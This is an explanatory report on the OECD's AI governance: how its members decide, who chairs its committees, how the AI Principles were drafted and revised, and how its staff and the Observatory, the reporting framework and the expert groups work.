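# Who leads the OECD's AI work: the AI Principles, the expert groups and the Global Partnership on AI

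## How the OECD makes decisions on AI and who chairs its committees

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental organisation based in Paris, with 38 member countries, most of them high-income. Twenty governments signed its founding treaty there on 14 December 1960 to promote growth, employment and world trade. Its members use it to compare policies, collect evidence and agree on common standards.

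The OECD began work on artificial intelligence in 2016 with a forum on the technology's prospects. On 22 May 2019 its members adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Its ten provisions are the OECD AI Principles. Five set out values for everyone involved with AI, such as transparency, safety and accountability, and five advise governments on matters such as research funding and skills. The members revised the text in November 2023 and May 2024.

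National governments make the OECD's decisions on AI, and their officials chair its committees. A permanent staff in Paris prepares drafts and meetings, and outside specialists give advice. A civil servant in Tokyo or Bratislava, an OECD employee in Paris and a professor on an expert group can therefore all fairly claim to be "leading AI at the OECD", though their powers differ a great deal.

### What a Recommendation is and what an Adherent promises

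The OECD Council, the governing body in which every member country has a seat, adopts Recommendations, which are not legally binding. The OECD describes them as political commitments and expects the governments that sign up to them to do their best to carry them out.

A treaty goes further than a Recommendation because it binds the states that become parties to it. A law also goes further, but the OECD cannot pass laws. Its nearest equivalent is a Decision, which binds every member except those that abstain. Under Article 6 of the OECD's *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960), a Decision does not bind a member until that member has completed its own constitutional procedures. A declaration is closer in force to a Recommendation, but the governments named in it adopt it individually, often at a ministerial meeting, whereas a Recommendation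 is an act of the organisation itself. The AI Recommendation accordingly ends by instructing one of the OECD's committees to write practical guidance and report back to the Council within five years of the latest revision, by May 2029.

An Adherent is a government that has committed to the Recommendation, whether or not it belongs to the OECD. In a report to the Council on how governments were applying the text, the OECD (2024) counted 46 Adherents as of December 2023: the 38 members plus Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. Each commits to promoting the five values-based principles and building the five recommendations into its national policy. The wording gives governments wide discretion. On research, for example, they "should consider long-term public investment", so a government can follow the recommendation and still decide not to invest.

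The Recommendation provides for no inspections or penalties. The main check is a survey sent twice a year to national contact points. By January 2024 the Adherents and the European Union had reported 850 policy initiatives, and 41 Adherents had a national AI strategy. Governments report this information themselves, so it is better evidence of activity than of compliance.

### The four roles

"Leading" can mean four things at the OECD, and only the first carries a vote.

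| Role | Who holds it | What they can do | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding | Member governments, through ministers or ambassadors in the Council and delegates in committees | Approve, amend or block a text | Impose a Recommendation on a member that abstains |
| Chairing | A national official whom fellow delegates elect | Run meetings, suggest priorities, look for wording that everyone can accept | Overrule a delegation |
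| Drafting and convening | The Secretariat, the OECD's permanent staff in Paris | Supply analysis, prepare drafts, organise meetings | Vote |
| Advising | Outside experts, business and other interested groups | Offer evidence and comment | Vote or veto |

The table looks like this because of the consensus rule. Under Article 6 of the Convention, the members make Recommendations "by mutual agreement of all the Members", unless they unanimously agree on another method for a special case. Each member has one vote, and any one member can block a draft by objecting. A member can also abstain, in which case the Recommendation applies only to the others. The OECD's *Internal Rules and Regulations* also refer to a separate resolution on decision-making by the Council and its standing committees, but the Convention remains the foundation.

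The Convention sets no voting rule for the specialist committees below the Council. Even so, a committee has little to gain from sending up a draft that a government opposes, because that government also has a seat on the Council and can object again there.

Because any delegation can refuse a text, chairs and staff have more influence than their lack of a vote would suggest. A chair can find wording that all 38 governments will accept, which no single government could achieve by voting. Committees work from analysis that they request from the Secretariat or that the Secretariat provides, according to the *Swiss OECD Chart* (2025), an organisation chart compiled by the Swiss Delegation to the OECD. Whoever writes the first draft determines much of what the delegates will argue over. But if a delegation refuses the result, staff can only offer a better draft.

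Staff are also supposed to be independent of member governments. Article 11 of the Convention forbids them to seek or receive instructions from any member, so a Japanese national on the staff, unlike a Japanese delegate, does not speak for Japan.

Advisers have the least say in the OECD's decisions on AI. The OECD.AI Network of Experts, which the organisation set up in February 2020, is an informal group of specialists from government, business, universities and civil society. Business at OECD, which represents companies in the organisation's work, also sends people to the twice-yearly meetings of the governments' Digital Policy Committee. It has its own group, which is also called the Digital Policy Committee. The draft agenda for a June 2026 event, the OECD's *Advancing International Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists Ulrik Vestergaard Knudsen, an executive at the company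 Netcompany, as "Co-Chair, Digital Policy Committee, Business at the OECD". He co-chairs the business group and has no vote in the governments' committee.

### From the Working Party to the Council

A text on AI normally passes through three bodies of government representatives. The Working Party on AI Governance does the detailed work and reports to the Digital Policy Committee, which also oversees working parties on subjects such as digital security and privacy. This committee was called the Committee on Digital Economy Policy when the AI Principles first appeared. It sends anything that needs the authority of the whole organisation to the Council.

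Delegates to the two lower bodies tend to be specialists from national ministries. Katarina de Brisis, a long-standing representative on the Digital Policy Committee, was a deputy director general at Norway's digitalisation ministry in 2025. Ambassadors to the OECD represent the same governments in the Council, though ministers usually do so once a year.

Only the Council can change the Recommendation, but the Digital Policy Committee can approve reports and guidance itself and clear them for publication, which the OECD calls declassifying them. For example, the committee approved and declassified one paper on 20 November 2025, a second committee on industry and innovation agreed in writing, and the Secretariat prepared the paper for publication (OECD, 2025).

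The Working Party's abbreviation, AIGO, causes trouble for anyone who reads the older documents, because it has belonged to two different bodies:

- **The 2018 expert group.** This was an informal group of more than 50 people from government, industry, trade unions, universities and civil society. It met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 to work out what the principles should cover. It could propose, but it could not adopt anything.
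- **The Working Party on AI Governance.** The Digital Policy Committee created this formal body of government delegates in 2022, as its AI work grew.

The OECD's 2024 report to the Council uses "AIGO" for both the original expert group and the later Working Party on AI Governance, two paragraphs apart, without explaining the difference. The date is the safest way to tell which is meant. Someone who "served on AIGO" in 2018 or early 2019 was an adviser, even if they worked for a ministry. A member in 2023 normally represented a government.

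### A worked example: the 2023 definition of an "AI system"

In 2023 the members rewrote the Recommendation's definition of an "AI system", partly to make clear that it covered generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. They adopted the change less than a month after the committee approved it.

On 16 October 2023 the Digital Policy Committee approved a draft definition in a joint session with the Working Party, so the draft cleared both the specialists and their parent committee on the same day. A delegation could have held it up there by refusing to agree or by asking for more time. The Secretariat and outside experts could have warned against the wording, but they had no vote to block it.

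The Council adopted the definition 23 days later, on 8 November. Any one of the 38 members could have stopped the change by objecting, even if its own delegate had accepted the draft in October. If a member had abstained, the new wording would not have applied to that country. The eight Adherents outside the OECD, including Brazil and Argentina, had no Council vote on the change, although they had undertaken to follow the text.

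The last step came on 15 December, when the committee approved an explanatory memorandum proposed by the Working Party. The memorandum accompanies the definition and helps readers interpret it. Delegates in the Working Party or the committee could have delayed the memorandum, but by then only the Council could change the definition again.

Although the updated definition is not legally binding, the OECD reported in 2024 that it had been taken up in both the European Union's AI Act, which is law, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which is a treaty. In its overview of the principles, the OECD also lists the United States and the United Nations among those that use its definition in their rules or guidance. A government that blocked the wording in November 2023 would have denied lawmakers elsewhere a common text, though they could still have written their own definitions.

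### The committee chairs and the Secretary-General

Yoichi Iida of Japan chaired the Digital Policy Committee in 2025. The Swiss chart lists him as chair on 11 February, and he introduced himself as chair at a session in Norway on 25 June, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #58 Collaborating for Trustworthy AI an Oecd Toolkit* (2025). He already chaired the committee, under its old name, when Poland's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *Inside the OECD* (2022), a booklet of interviews with committee chairs.

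Iida has worked on OECD standards as an employee in Paris, as an official of a member government and as a chair, with different powers in each role. He joined Japan's posts and telecommunications ministry in the late 1980s and worked in the OECD Secretariat's information and communications policy division in the early 1990s. He told the Polish ministry's interviewer that he had hoped ever since to return as a national delegate. In 2019 he chaired the digital economy task force of the G20, the group of large economies whose leaders took up principles drawn from the OECD's that June. By May 2025 he was a special policy adviser at Japan's communications ministry, according to his Asia Tech x Singapore speaker profile, *Yoichi Iida* (2025).

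These roles are easy to confuse in public. In the captions of another session, the Internet Governance Forum's *Open Forum #30 High-level review of AI governance including the discussion* (2025), Iida introduces himself as "the Chair of OECD", though the Forum warns that its captions may contain errors. The OECD has no such post. Iida chaired one committee, and the Council has its own chair.

Juraj Čorba of Slovakia chaired the Working Party in 2024, according to his OECD speaker page for an event that year. The page also lists him as co-chair of the Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative that joined its work with the OECD's in July 2024. He was a senior expert on digital regulation at Slovakia's informatisation ministry and led the country's expert-level negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, both of which took up the OECD's definition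 of AI. An older biography on the OECD's AI website describes him only as a member of the Working Party.

The holders of the two chairs in late 2026 are unconfirmed. The Swiss chart of February 2025 lists no chair for the Working Party, but it does include a Swiss official, Isabelle Lois, as a member of its bureau, the small group of delegates that helps steer a committee's work. The draft agenda of June 2026 names OECD staff and government ministers but no chair of either body. Iida can therefore be safely cited as a chair for 2025 and Čorba for 2024, but neither can be safely cited as a current chair.

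Mathias Cormann of Australia was Secretary-General in June 2026, when the draft agenda listed him to open the event. The Council appoints the Secretary-General for a five-year term. Under the Convention, the Secretary-General appoints staff within plans that the Council approves, presents the annual budget for its approval, and may submit proposals to the Council or any other OECD body. The Secretary-General also chairs the Council when ambassadors meet, while a member country chairs it when ministers meet.

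Cormann's office therefore controls much of what reaches the delegates by deciding who writes the drafts, how much money can be requested for the AI work, and which proposals come from the organisation itself. But in November 2023, for example, Cormann could have proposed a different definition of an AI system only for governments to consider; adopting it would have required the agreement of governments he had no power to instruct.

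## Who drafted the AI Principles of 2019 and the revisions of 2023 and 2024

The AI Principles took a year to write, from May 2018 to May 2019. An expert group worked out the main concepts, national delegates turned them into a Recommendation with help from OECD staff, and ministers adopted it. Government delegates led the 2023 and 2024 revisions from the start.

### The 2018 expert group

In May 2018 the Digital Policy Committee agreed to form the expert group. The committee hoped to have a draft Recommendation during 2019, but the plan was still tentative in the autumn of 2018. Two OECD staff members put a question mark after the words "OECD Council Recommendation on AI" in their 10 October presentation to parliamentarians, *OECD Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Perset and Nishigata, 2018).

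The group met in Paris in September and November 2018. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) hosted the third meeting in January 2019, alongside its own policy congress, and the United Arab Emirates' AI ministry hosted the last in Dubai in February.

Wonki Min, a vice-minister at South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT, chaired the group. He also chaired its parent committee, which had to approve the group's proposed principles a month after the Dubai meeting. Two subgroups did the conceptual work. Javier Juárez Mojica, a commissioner at Mexico's telecommunications regulator, and Marko Grobelnik, an AI researcher at Slovenia's Jožef Stefan Institute, moderated the subgroup on what AI is. Jim Kurose of the US National Science Foundation and Nozha Boujemaa of INRIA, France's computing research institute, moderated the subgroup on the life cycle of an AI system.

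The OECD's list of participants has 55 members.

| Group on the list | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 31 | Fiona Alexander (US Department of Commerce), Osamu Sudoh (University of Tokyo, for Japan) |
| European Commission | 2 | Irina Orssich |
| Business | 4 | Carolyn Nguyen (Microsoft), Barry O'Brien (IBM) |
| Trade unions | 2 | Christina Colclough (UNI Global Union) |
| Civil society | 2 | Marc Rotenberg (Electronic Privacy Information Center) |
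| Technical community | 1 | Konstantinos Karachalios (IEEE, an engineers' association) |
| Invited experts | 13 | Jack Clark (OpenAI), Verity Harding (DeepMind) |

These labels overstate the number of officials and understate the number of people from technology companies. Sudoh was a professor, and the only person listed for New Zealand was a university lecturer. Clark and Harding came from AI developers but sat as invited experts, as did employees of Element AI and Telekom Innovation Laboratories, so at least eight members came from the technology sector rather than four.

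The 31 national representatives came from 23 countries: 20 OECD members, plus Russia, Singapore and the UAE. Nobody represented China, India or any African country. Sixteen of the OECD's 36 members at the time, including Italy, Spain and Norway, also had no representative, so their governments could not argue over the text until the committee stage.

Taking part in the group had little to do with adopting the principles later. None of the six countries outside the OECD that adopted them in May 2019 had a national entry on the group's list. Singapore became an Adherent later, but Russia and the UAE, which had taken part, were still not Adherents in December 2023.

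The experts had many earlier AI guidelines to work from. *AI policies and initiatives*, a chapter of a 2019 OECD book, lists more than two dozen sets that companies, governments, researchers and unions had already written. Several came from organisations with people in the group, including UNI Global Union and the IEEE. Transparency, safety and accountability were already common themes, so the group's task was largely to select among existing ideas and agree on terms.

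### From the experts' paper to the adopted text

The OECD published the group's paper, *Scoping the OECD AI Principles* (OECD, 2019), on 15 November 2019, almost six months after governments adopted the final text. According to its abstract, the paper sets out a common understanding of an AI system and a framework for the stages of its life cycle, which were the subjects of the two subgroups.

The experts' influence is easiest to see in the Recommendation's formal definitions of an AI system and its life cycle. The 2019 text defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. It divides the life cycle into four phases: design, data and models; verification and validation; deployment; and operation and monitoring.

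It is much harder to tell what the delegates changed. In its history of the text, the OECD says that the committee drew on the group's final document, consulted other OECD bodies and approved a draft at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019, but it does not list the committee's amendments. Some passages clearly serve governmental purposes, such as the preamble's references to earlier OECD standards and the closing instructions to the committee, which had to report on its practical guidance by the end of 2019. For the values, the OECD's history does not show what came from the experts and what came from the delegates.

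The OECD has also described the experts' role in different ways. In its 2024 report to the Council, it wrote that the expert group "led" the work. In a flyer issued at the time of adoption, the OECD (2019) wrote that the experts made proposals, which the OECD then developed into the principles. The Berkman Klein Center's *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* gives much the same account as the flyer, and two staff members of the Harvard centre, Ryan Budish and Urs Gasser, were in the group. The flyer's account fits the procedure better, because the experts last met in February and the committee approved the draft in March.

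The Recommendation does not name the staff who drafted it. The best clue is the OECD's companion book, *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, whose core authors are Karine Perset, Nishigata and Aranda. Perset also edited and co-ordinated the volume. Anne Carblanc, who headed their division, oversaw the work with Andrew Wyckoff and Dirk Pilat, the director and deputy director for science, technology and innovation. The authors thank all four subgroup moderators for their comments. The same small team was therefore working closely with the experts while the Recommendation took shape. It probably prepared drafts of that text too, but the acknowledgements cover only the book.

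Ministers adopted the Recommendation on 22 May 2019. The OECD's announcement, which appears in AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), names the 36 members and six other countries: Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania.

### The ten provisions

The five values-based principles (1.1 to 1.5) mostly concern "AI actors", the people and organisations that build, deploy or operate the systems. Provisions 2.1 to 2.5 are the recommendations to governments. The headings below are from 2019.

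| Provision | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| 1.1 Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Use AI to benefit people and the planet and to reduce inequalities |
| 1.2 Human-centred values and fairness | Respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, with suitable safeguards |
| 1.3 Transparency and explainability | Tell people when they are dealing with AI, and let those it harms challenge the outcome |
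| 1.4 Robustness, security and safety | Keep systems safe throughout their lives, including under foreseeable misuse |
| 1.5 Accountability | Answer for how systems work, according to one's role |
| 2.1 Investing in AI research and development | Consider public funding for research and open datasets |
| 2.2 Fostering a digital ecosystem for AI | Widen access to infrastructure and to ways of sharing data |
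| 2.3 Shaping an enabling policy environment for AI | Review existing rules and consider testing systems in controlled settings |
| 2.4 Building human capacity and preparing for labour market transformation | Train people and support workers who lose their jobs |
| 2.5 International co-operation for trustworthy AI | Share knowledge and develop common technical standards and measurements |

### The G20 version and China's assent

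Under Japan's presidency, G20 ministers met in Tsukuba on 8 and 9 June 2019 and attached a set of G20 AI Principles to their statement. The attachment reproduced the OECD's five values-based principles and its five recommendations to governments. The ministers supported the principles but only took note of the recommendations.

The G20's leaders welcomed the result at their Osaka summit later that month. The OECD wrote in its 2024 report that leaders had "endorsed" the G20 principles, but its background note to the Recommendation uses the weaker word "welcomed".

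As a G20 member, China gave political support to principles that call for respect for human rights and democratic values, but it did not become an Adherent and made no commitment to the OECD to carry out the ten provisions. India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa were in the same position in December 2023. The 2023 and 2024 revisions changed the OECD's text but not what the G20 had agreed. The G20 text shows that the wording was acceptable well beyond the OECD, but it is weak evidence that those governments intended to act on it.

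### The five edits of 2023

The 2019 definition of an AI system covered predictions, recommendations and decisions. It did not mention text or images, which became an awkward gap once chatbots and image generators were in wide use. The OECD lists five purposes for the edits that the Council adopted in November 2023:

- The objectives of a system may now be explicit or implicit. The old text referred to "human-defined objectives", which fits a chess program better than a language model that has picked up many of its habits from training data.
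- The definition now mentions the input from which a system infers how to produce its outputs. People or machines may provide that input.
- "Content" joins the list of outputs, so that the text clearly applies to generative AI.
- "Physical" replaces "real" in the phrase about the environments that a system can influence, for clarity and to match other international texts.
- Systems now vary in their "adaptiveness after deployment" as well as in their autonomy, because some continue to change once they are in use.

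### How the five-year report led to the 2024 changes

The 2019 Recommendation required the committee to report to the Council within five years. The committee gave the job to the Working Party on AI Governance, which prepared the report and the draft amendments. Outside experts supplied analysis through other OECD groups, but no group like the 2018 expert group preceded the drafting.

In December 2023 the delegates received a questionnaire on their difficulties with the principles and on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI. There were 46 Adherents, but the OECD's chart of opportunities is based on only 17 respondents and its chart of risks on seven. The report's references to the views of "most Adherents" can therefore only mean most of those that replied.

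The replies still suggested some of the changes. Respondents ranked disinformation and cybersecurity threats as the top risks. Some wanted the OECD to check whether the principles suited the most advanced models, and others asked for regular reviews. The report combined these answers with national policy data and the OECD's own research, and gave a separate reason for each main change.

The 2019 text already called for AI systems to stay safe under foreseeable misuse. The report argued for going further because AI systems had become more sophisticated and generative AI had made false content more convincing. Under provision 1.2, AI actors should now address risks from deliberate misuse, accidental misuse and uses the designers did not intend. They should also address misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies, while respecting freedom of expression. Provision 1.4 adds mechanisms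 to strengthen "information integrity", which in the report includes people's ability to find accurate information from a range of sources.

The same provision now calls for ways to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. The report traces this change to discussions about humans losing control of AI, notably at the United Kingdom's AI safety summit in November 2023. Loss of control was still largely a concern about future systems when governments added this safeguard in 2024, so its origin fits poorly with the OECD's blog post on the update. That post, *Evolving with innovation*, maintains that the principles deal with tangible risks and leave hypothetical scenarios to other work.

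Traceability means keeping records of the data, processes and decisions behind a system so that someone can examine its outputs later. The members moved traceability and risk management from the safety provision to the accountability provision because both apply to all the values and every stage of a system's life. The accountability provision also gained references to intellectual property, labour rights and co-operation with suppliers and users.

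Two other changes reflect developments since 2019. Provision 1.1 now explicitly mentions environmental sustainability; the report discusses the energy and water that AI computing consumes. Under provision 2.3, governments should make their AI rules "interoperable", or compatible enough to work together. Governments had far more rules to reconcile than in 2019, when few countries had any specific to AI.

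The report is dated 24 April 2024, and ministers adopted the revisions on 3 May. The final text includes all the main changes the report proposed. Since the Working Party had prepared the diagnosis and the amendments together, this match suggests that delegates prepared thoroughly, but it is little evidence of how convincing an outsider would have found the case.

### The definition in European law

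The definition is the part of the Recommendation most widely used in law. The OECD reported in April 2024 that the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention used it. Neither text was final then, but both received final approval in May. The convention's drafters also used the OECD's new definition of the AI life cycle before OECD members had adopted it.

A definition has more force in the AI Act than in a Recommendation because it helps decide which products fall under the law's rules for AI systems, including the assessments that high-risk systems must pass before they go on sale. Software outside the definition is not covered by those rules, although the Act places separate duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as publishing a summary of their training content. The EU created those duties, while the OECD supplied wording for the definition that European negotiators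 could adopt without reopening the debate.

### Are non-binding principles too vague?

A text that every member government must accept is likely to be vague, and some of the governments that signed the AI Principles have found them so. In replies to the 2023 questionnaire, the main complaint was that the values were too general to turn into practical measures. Several governments also thought the principles could not deal with AI's risks without regulation. The OECD has since planned a toolkit with a self-assessment and examples from different countries, in effect accepting that the principles need more explanation.

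The same blog post on the 2024 update makes the case for leaving the principles general, though its authors were not giving the OECD's official view. They argue that countries differ in their laws, cultures and resources, and that a non-binding text lets each government adapt them at a pace it can manage. The 2019 flyer cites the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines as a precedent. They were also non-binding, and the OECD credits them with shaping privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia.

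Provision 1.3, on transparency, is a fair test of both arguments. Under the 2019 wording, an applicant refused a loan by a bank's AI system should be able to challenge the outcome using "plain and easy-to-understand information" on the factors and logic behind it. The 2024 wording extends such information to everyone affected and adds the sources of the data, but only "where feasible and useful". A person harmed by the system should still receive enough information to challenge the result. The provision sets no deadline, names no authority to hear complaints, and leaves the bank to judge what is feasible. The critics are right on this point, because the applicant cannot enforce any of it.

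The OECD's argument is stronger if provision 1.3 is judged by what governments can build on it. In its 2024 report, the OECD describes a Spanish law that requires transparency for AI systems that affect working conditions, a British recording standard for public bodies, and public registers of algorithms in Helsinki and Amsterdam. It would have been hard to fit all of these under a single binding rule. But the report also includes a French law from 2016, three years before the principles. Such examples show that national rules are compatible with provision 1.3, but not that the provision caused them.

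The definition of an AI system complicates both positions. All the members agreed on it even though it is fairly precise, and lawmakers borrowed it because they wanted common wording rather than room to adapt. It was probably easier to agree on because a definition imposes no duties by itself. The transparency provision, which recommends action by banks, employers and public bodies, is more heavily qualified.

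## The OECD staff, the AI Policy Observatory and the expert groups

The AI Principles are general, so the staff who turn them into surveys, statistics and guidance have a lot of discretion. That work falls mainly to the Division for AI and Emerging Digital Technologies, part of the OECD Secretariat in Paris. Sara Rendtorff-Smith has headed the division since January 2026. Karine Perset is its deputy head, although she is better known and people commonly describe her as the OECD's head of AI.

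### Who runs the division

Perset's changing titles explain some of the confusion. In June 2024 she was head of the AI Policy Observatory (OECD.AI), the OECD's public website for AI policy and data. By April 2025 she was also acting head of the whole division, according to a Singapore conference profile, SCAI's *Karine Perset* (2025), and she was still acting head in September. In November 2026 her OECD profile, *Karine Perset*, listed her as deputy head. She oversees the Observatory, the expert network and the staff work for the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which together make up most of the OECD's AI work that outsiders see.

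She came to AI from internet policy. She advised the committee that governments use to deal with ICANN, which co-ordinates internet domain names, and was counsellor to the OECD's director for science and technology. Rendtorff-Smith had worked in diplomacy and peacekeeping. According to her OECD profile, *Sara Rendtorff-Smith*, she was chief adviser on technology, peace and security at Denmark's mission to the United Nations, and earlier led applied research on AI policy at MIT.

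Two more senior officials oversee the division. Jerry Sheehan has directed the Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation since 2023, when Andrew Wyckoff retired. He spent most of his career in US science policy, including two periods in the White House science office, but had also worked as an OECD economist and chaired an OECD working party, according to the OECD's *Jerry Sheehan*. His deputy Audrey Plonk, who spent more than a decade at the chipmaker Intel, oversees AI, digital policy, data and security, according to *Audrey Plonk* (2026), her profile for the UN agency ITU.

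In a September 2025 interview with Kevin Werbach on the podcast The Road to Accountable AI (*Karine Perset*, 2025), Perset described the OECD as a place where governments with different approaches can work from the same evidence and build common tools, such as a shared format for reporting AI incidents. She argued that countries risk repeating one another's mistakes without compatible safeguards. Her account of the OECD's role is a fair description of an organisation that cannot pass laws, though it leaves open who decides what counts as evidence.

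### How the Observatory collects national policies

OECD.AI depends on the twice-yearly survey of national contact points, who report what each initiative does, what kind of policy instrument it is, its budget and who it is meant for. Their answers go into a database that anyone can search by country or type of policy.

In January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. In 2025 the OECD replaced it with a redesigned version, the Policy Navigator, which OECD staff said held more than 1,300 initiatives when they introduced it. The newest figure, from the mid-2026 documentation for the OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*, is 2,297 initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions.

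Part of the increase comes from better collection, so it does not show that governments more than doubled their AI policies in two and a half years. Both national officials and OECD analysts add entries, and before the Toolkit's release the analysts searched for missing initiatives so that every type of policy had some examples from several regions.

The entries also vary, and some predate the AI Principles, which governments adopted in 2019. *Table 1*, a Centre for International Governance Innovation paper on the entries of 62 governments, found a Belgian research programme that began in 1986 and an Australian one from 1991. Both may well support AI today, but they cannot be responses to the principles. New submissions appear on the site immediately. Analysts and contact points then check the entries, but the Secretariat does not judge whether the policies work.

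### Incidents, scores and a toolkit

The AI Incidents Monitor tracks events in which AI has caused harm or nearly did. It starts from reports in the international media because companies and public bodies do not disclose many incidents. OECD staff acknowledged in *AI Incidents* that press and academic reports probably cover only a small subset of what happens, yet they described the increase in incidents as exponential. The monitor is useful for spotting new kinds of harm but much weaker as a measure of how quickly harm is growing, because journalists also write far more about AI than they used to.

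The OECD.AI Index is the most ambitious of the measurement projects. It combines 28 indicators to compare how OECD members are carrying out the Recommendation. The OECD (2026) published the technical paper for the Index on 19 February 2026. Statisticians build this kind of index by putting different quantities on a common scale, estimating missing values, weighting each indicator and adding up the results. Changing the weights can change a country's score even if nothing has changed in the country.

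According to the OECD's foreword to the paper, the Index follows the five recommendations to governments, which cover subjects such as research, skills and international co-operation. The five values-based principles have no section of their own. A government could therefore score well for its research spending and computing capacity even if people had no practical way to challenge an algorithm's decision.

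The OECD released the AI Policy Toolkit on 2 June 2026. An official starts by filling in a questionnaire on six areas: governance, research and investment, computing and energy, data, adoption, and skills. For each policy, the official answers "No/Don't know", "Planned", "In progress" or "Yes/Implemented". The Toolkit then lists the gaps, without giving a score, and searches for examples of what other countries have done, starting with those in the same UN regional group. A ministry with a strategy and a national AI body might find that it has no training for civil servants, then read how a neighbouring country set up such training.

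Language models do much of the searching. Several models check whether an example fits the policy in question, and OECD analysts review the doubtful cases. The user can then ask questions about one document at a time and see the relevant page beside the answer. This is slower than asking for a summary of all the documents, but it makes mistakes easier to catch.

The OECD had consulted widely, through regional workshops and 14 interviews or written responses from officials and development agencies. It did not fully test the finished product with users before release, and the OECD (2026) still called the Toolkit a pilot in the outcomes of its June ministerial meeting. The third part, a set of factsheets on how to carry out each policy, had not yet appeared.

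### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The OECD also collects reports from companies. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 group of large advanced economies launched a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code lists 11 actions, including assessing risks and reporting incidents. The G7 then asked the OECD for a way to see what the signatories were doing. The resulting Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework opened in February 2025, and organisations published 25 reports that year. Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed the first 20 in an OECD paper.

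Version 2.0 followed on 28 May 2026. It has simpler forms for small companies and different questions for those who build models and those who only use them. It also covers AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence. More than 50 organisations had promised to report under it by the launch, according to the OECD (2026).

By 19 November the OECD's public list had 35 reports from 2026, about 20 of them from organisations that had promised to report. Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Cohere had reported, as had RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and a preparatory school in South Korea. Of the 31 reports published on 2 October, nine came from France and seven from Japan, while no Chinese developer appeared. Mistral AI and Capgemini had promised reports but were not yet on the list.

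Nobody at the OECD checks whether the reports are true. Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the Secretariat confirms that the organisation comes from an eligible jurisdiction, has answered every question and has provided working links. It may privately ask for further evidence. It can also remove an organisation from the list of participants for giving inaccurate information or acting against its own report. But because there are no routine checks, a journalist, researcher or employee would probably have to discover the problem first.

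The rules also require a new report at least every 12 months. SoftBank's latest on the November list dated from April 2025.

The OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, a staff blog post of 23 November 2026, introduced the results from the 31 reports submitted between June and September. Tick-boxes now accompany many of the written answers, so readers can count how many organisations claim a given practice. The second post, the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* of 1 December, did that for agents:

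| What the organisations reported | Number |
|---|---|
| Build or deploy AI agents | 26 of 31 |
| Have specific practices for identifying the risks of agents | 20 of those 26 |
| Describe how they cover agents in risk management throughout a system's life | 16 of those 26 |
| Assess the whole system, including the agent's tools, data and connections | 8 of those 26 |

The last row is the most worrying because an agent that can send email or change a database poses risks that a test of the underlying model may miss. Fewer than a third of these organisations described assessing the whole system, though others may do so without mentioning it. But the organisations volunteered and knew the public would read their answers, so the figures probably make the industry as a whole look better than it is.

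Outside opinion has been fairly favourable. Kerry, Kornbluh and colleagues (2026), writing for the Brookings Institution, called the framework a significant advance in international AI governance; Kornbluh is a former US ambassador to the OECD. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, written by two people from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, compares version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and its code of practice. Four-fifths of the questions touch on something the EU rules cover, and 58% of those, or a little under half of all the questions, match at least partly. A company that has already prepared its EU documentation can reuse much of it, which makes reporting cheaper, but a good part of its report then describes what the law already requires.

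### How the expert network works

The staff draw on outside specialists through the OECD.AI Network of Experts. Member governments and partner countries nominate people to it, as do the European Commission and four recognised bodies that represent business, trade unions, civil society and internet engineers. Delegations renew or replace their nominees every year. The Secretariat then adds experts to fill gaps in expertise and improve regional and gender balance, according to the OECD's description of the network.

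Smaller groups on particular subjects do most of the work. Their co-chairs guide the programme and the papers. Under the OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024), the Secretariat nominates co-chairs and consults member countries before the selection. The groups are not official OECD bodies and cannot issue guidance in the OECD's name.

The OECD announced the Expert Group on AI Futures in July 2023 to consider the long-term benefits and risks of AI, and ran it jointly with the foresight unit in the Secretary-General's office. Its co-chairs were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics; and Michael Schönstein, a German government official. The group was to meet for 90 minutes every six to eight weeks to discuss topics that the co-chairs and the Observatory's staff proposed in advance.

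By June 2024 the group had more than 65 members. Research, discussion and a survey of the members had produced 21 possible benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options, according to the OECD (2024) summary of that month's meeting. The draft report cut each list to ten. Rossi asked members for comments, which the Secretariat was to work into the text. The draft then had to go to the government delegates in the Working Party on AI Governance before publication.

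The report came out in November 2024. The Living Library's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* reproduces its abstract. The report lists ten potential benefits of AI, including faster scientific progress, and ten potential risks, including more sophisticated cyberattacks and the concentration of power.

Narrowing 38 risks to ten can leave out a lot. At the June meeting, some members wanted a separate programme on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks, and on the danger of losing control of it. Others thought the subject already received too much attention. The co-chairs and staff proposed reserving formal OECD publications for matters on which experts broadly agreed and which member governments would fully support, and using blog posts or working papers for more exploratory ideas.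 This is sensible, but it keeps the sharpest disagreements out of the documents governments are most likely to read. The group also met under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids participants from revealing who said what, so outsiders cannot tell whose comments changed the draft.

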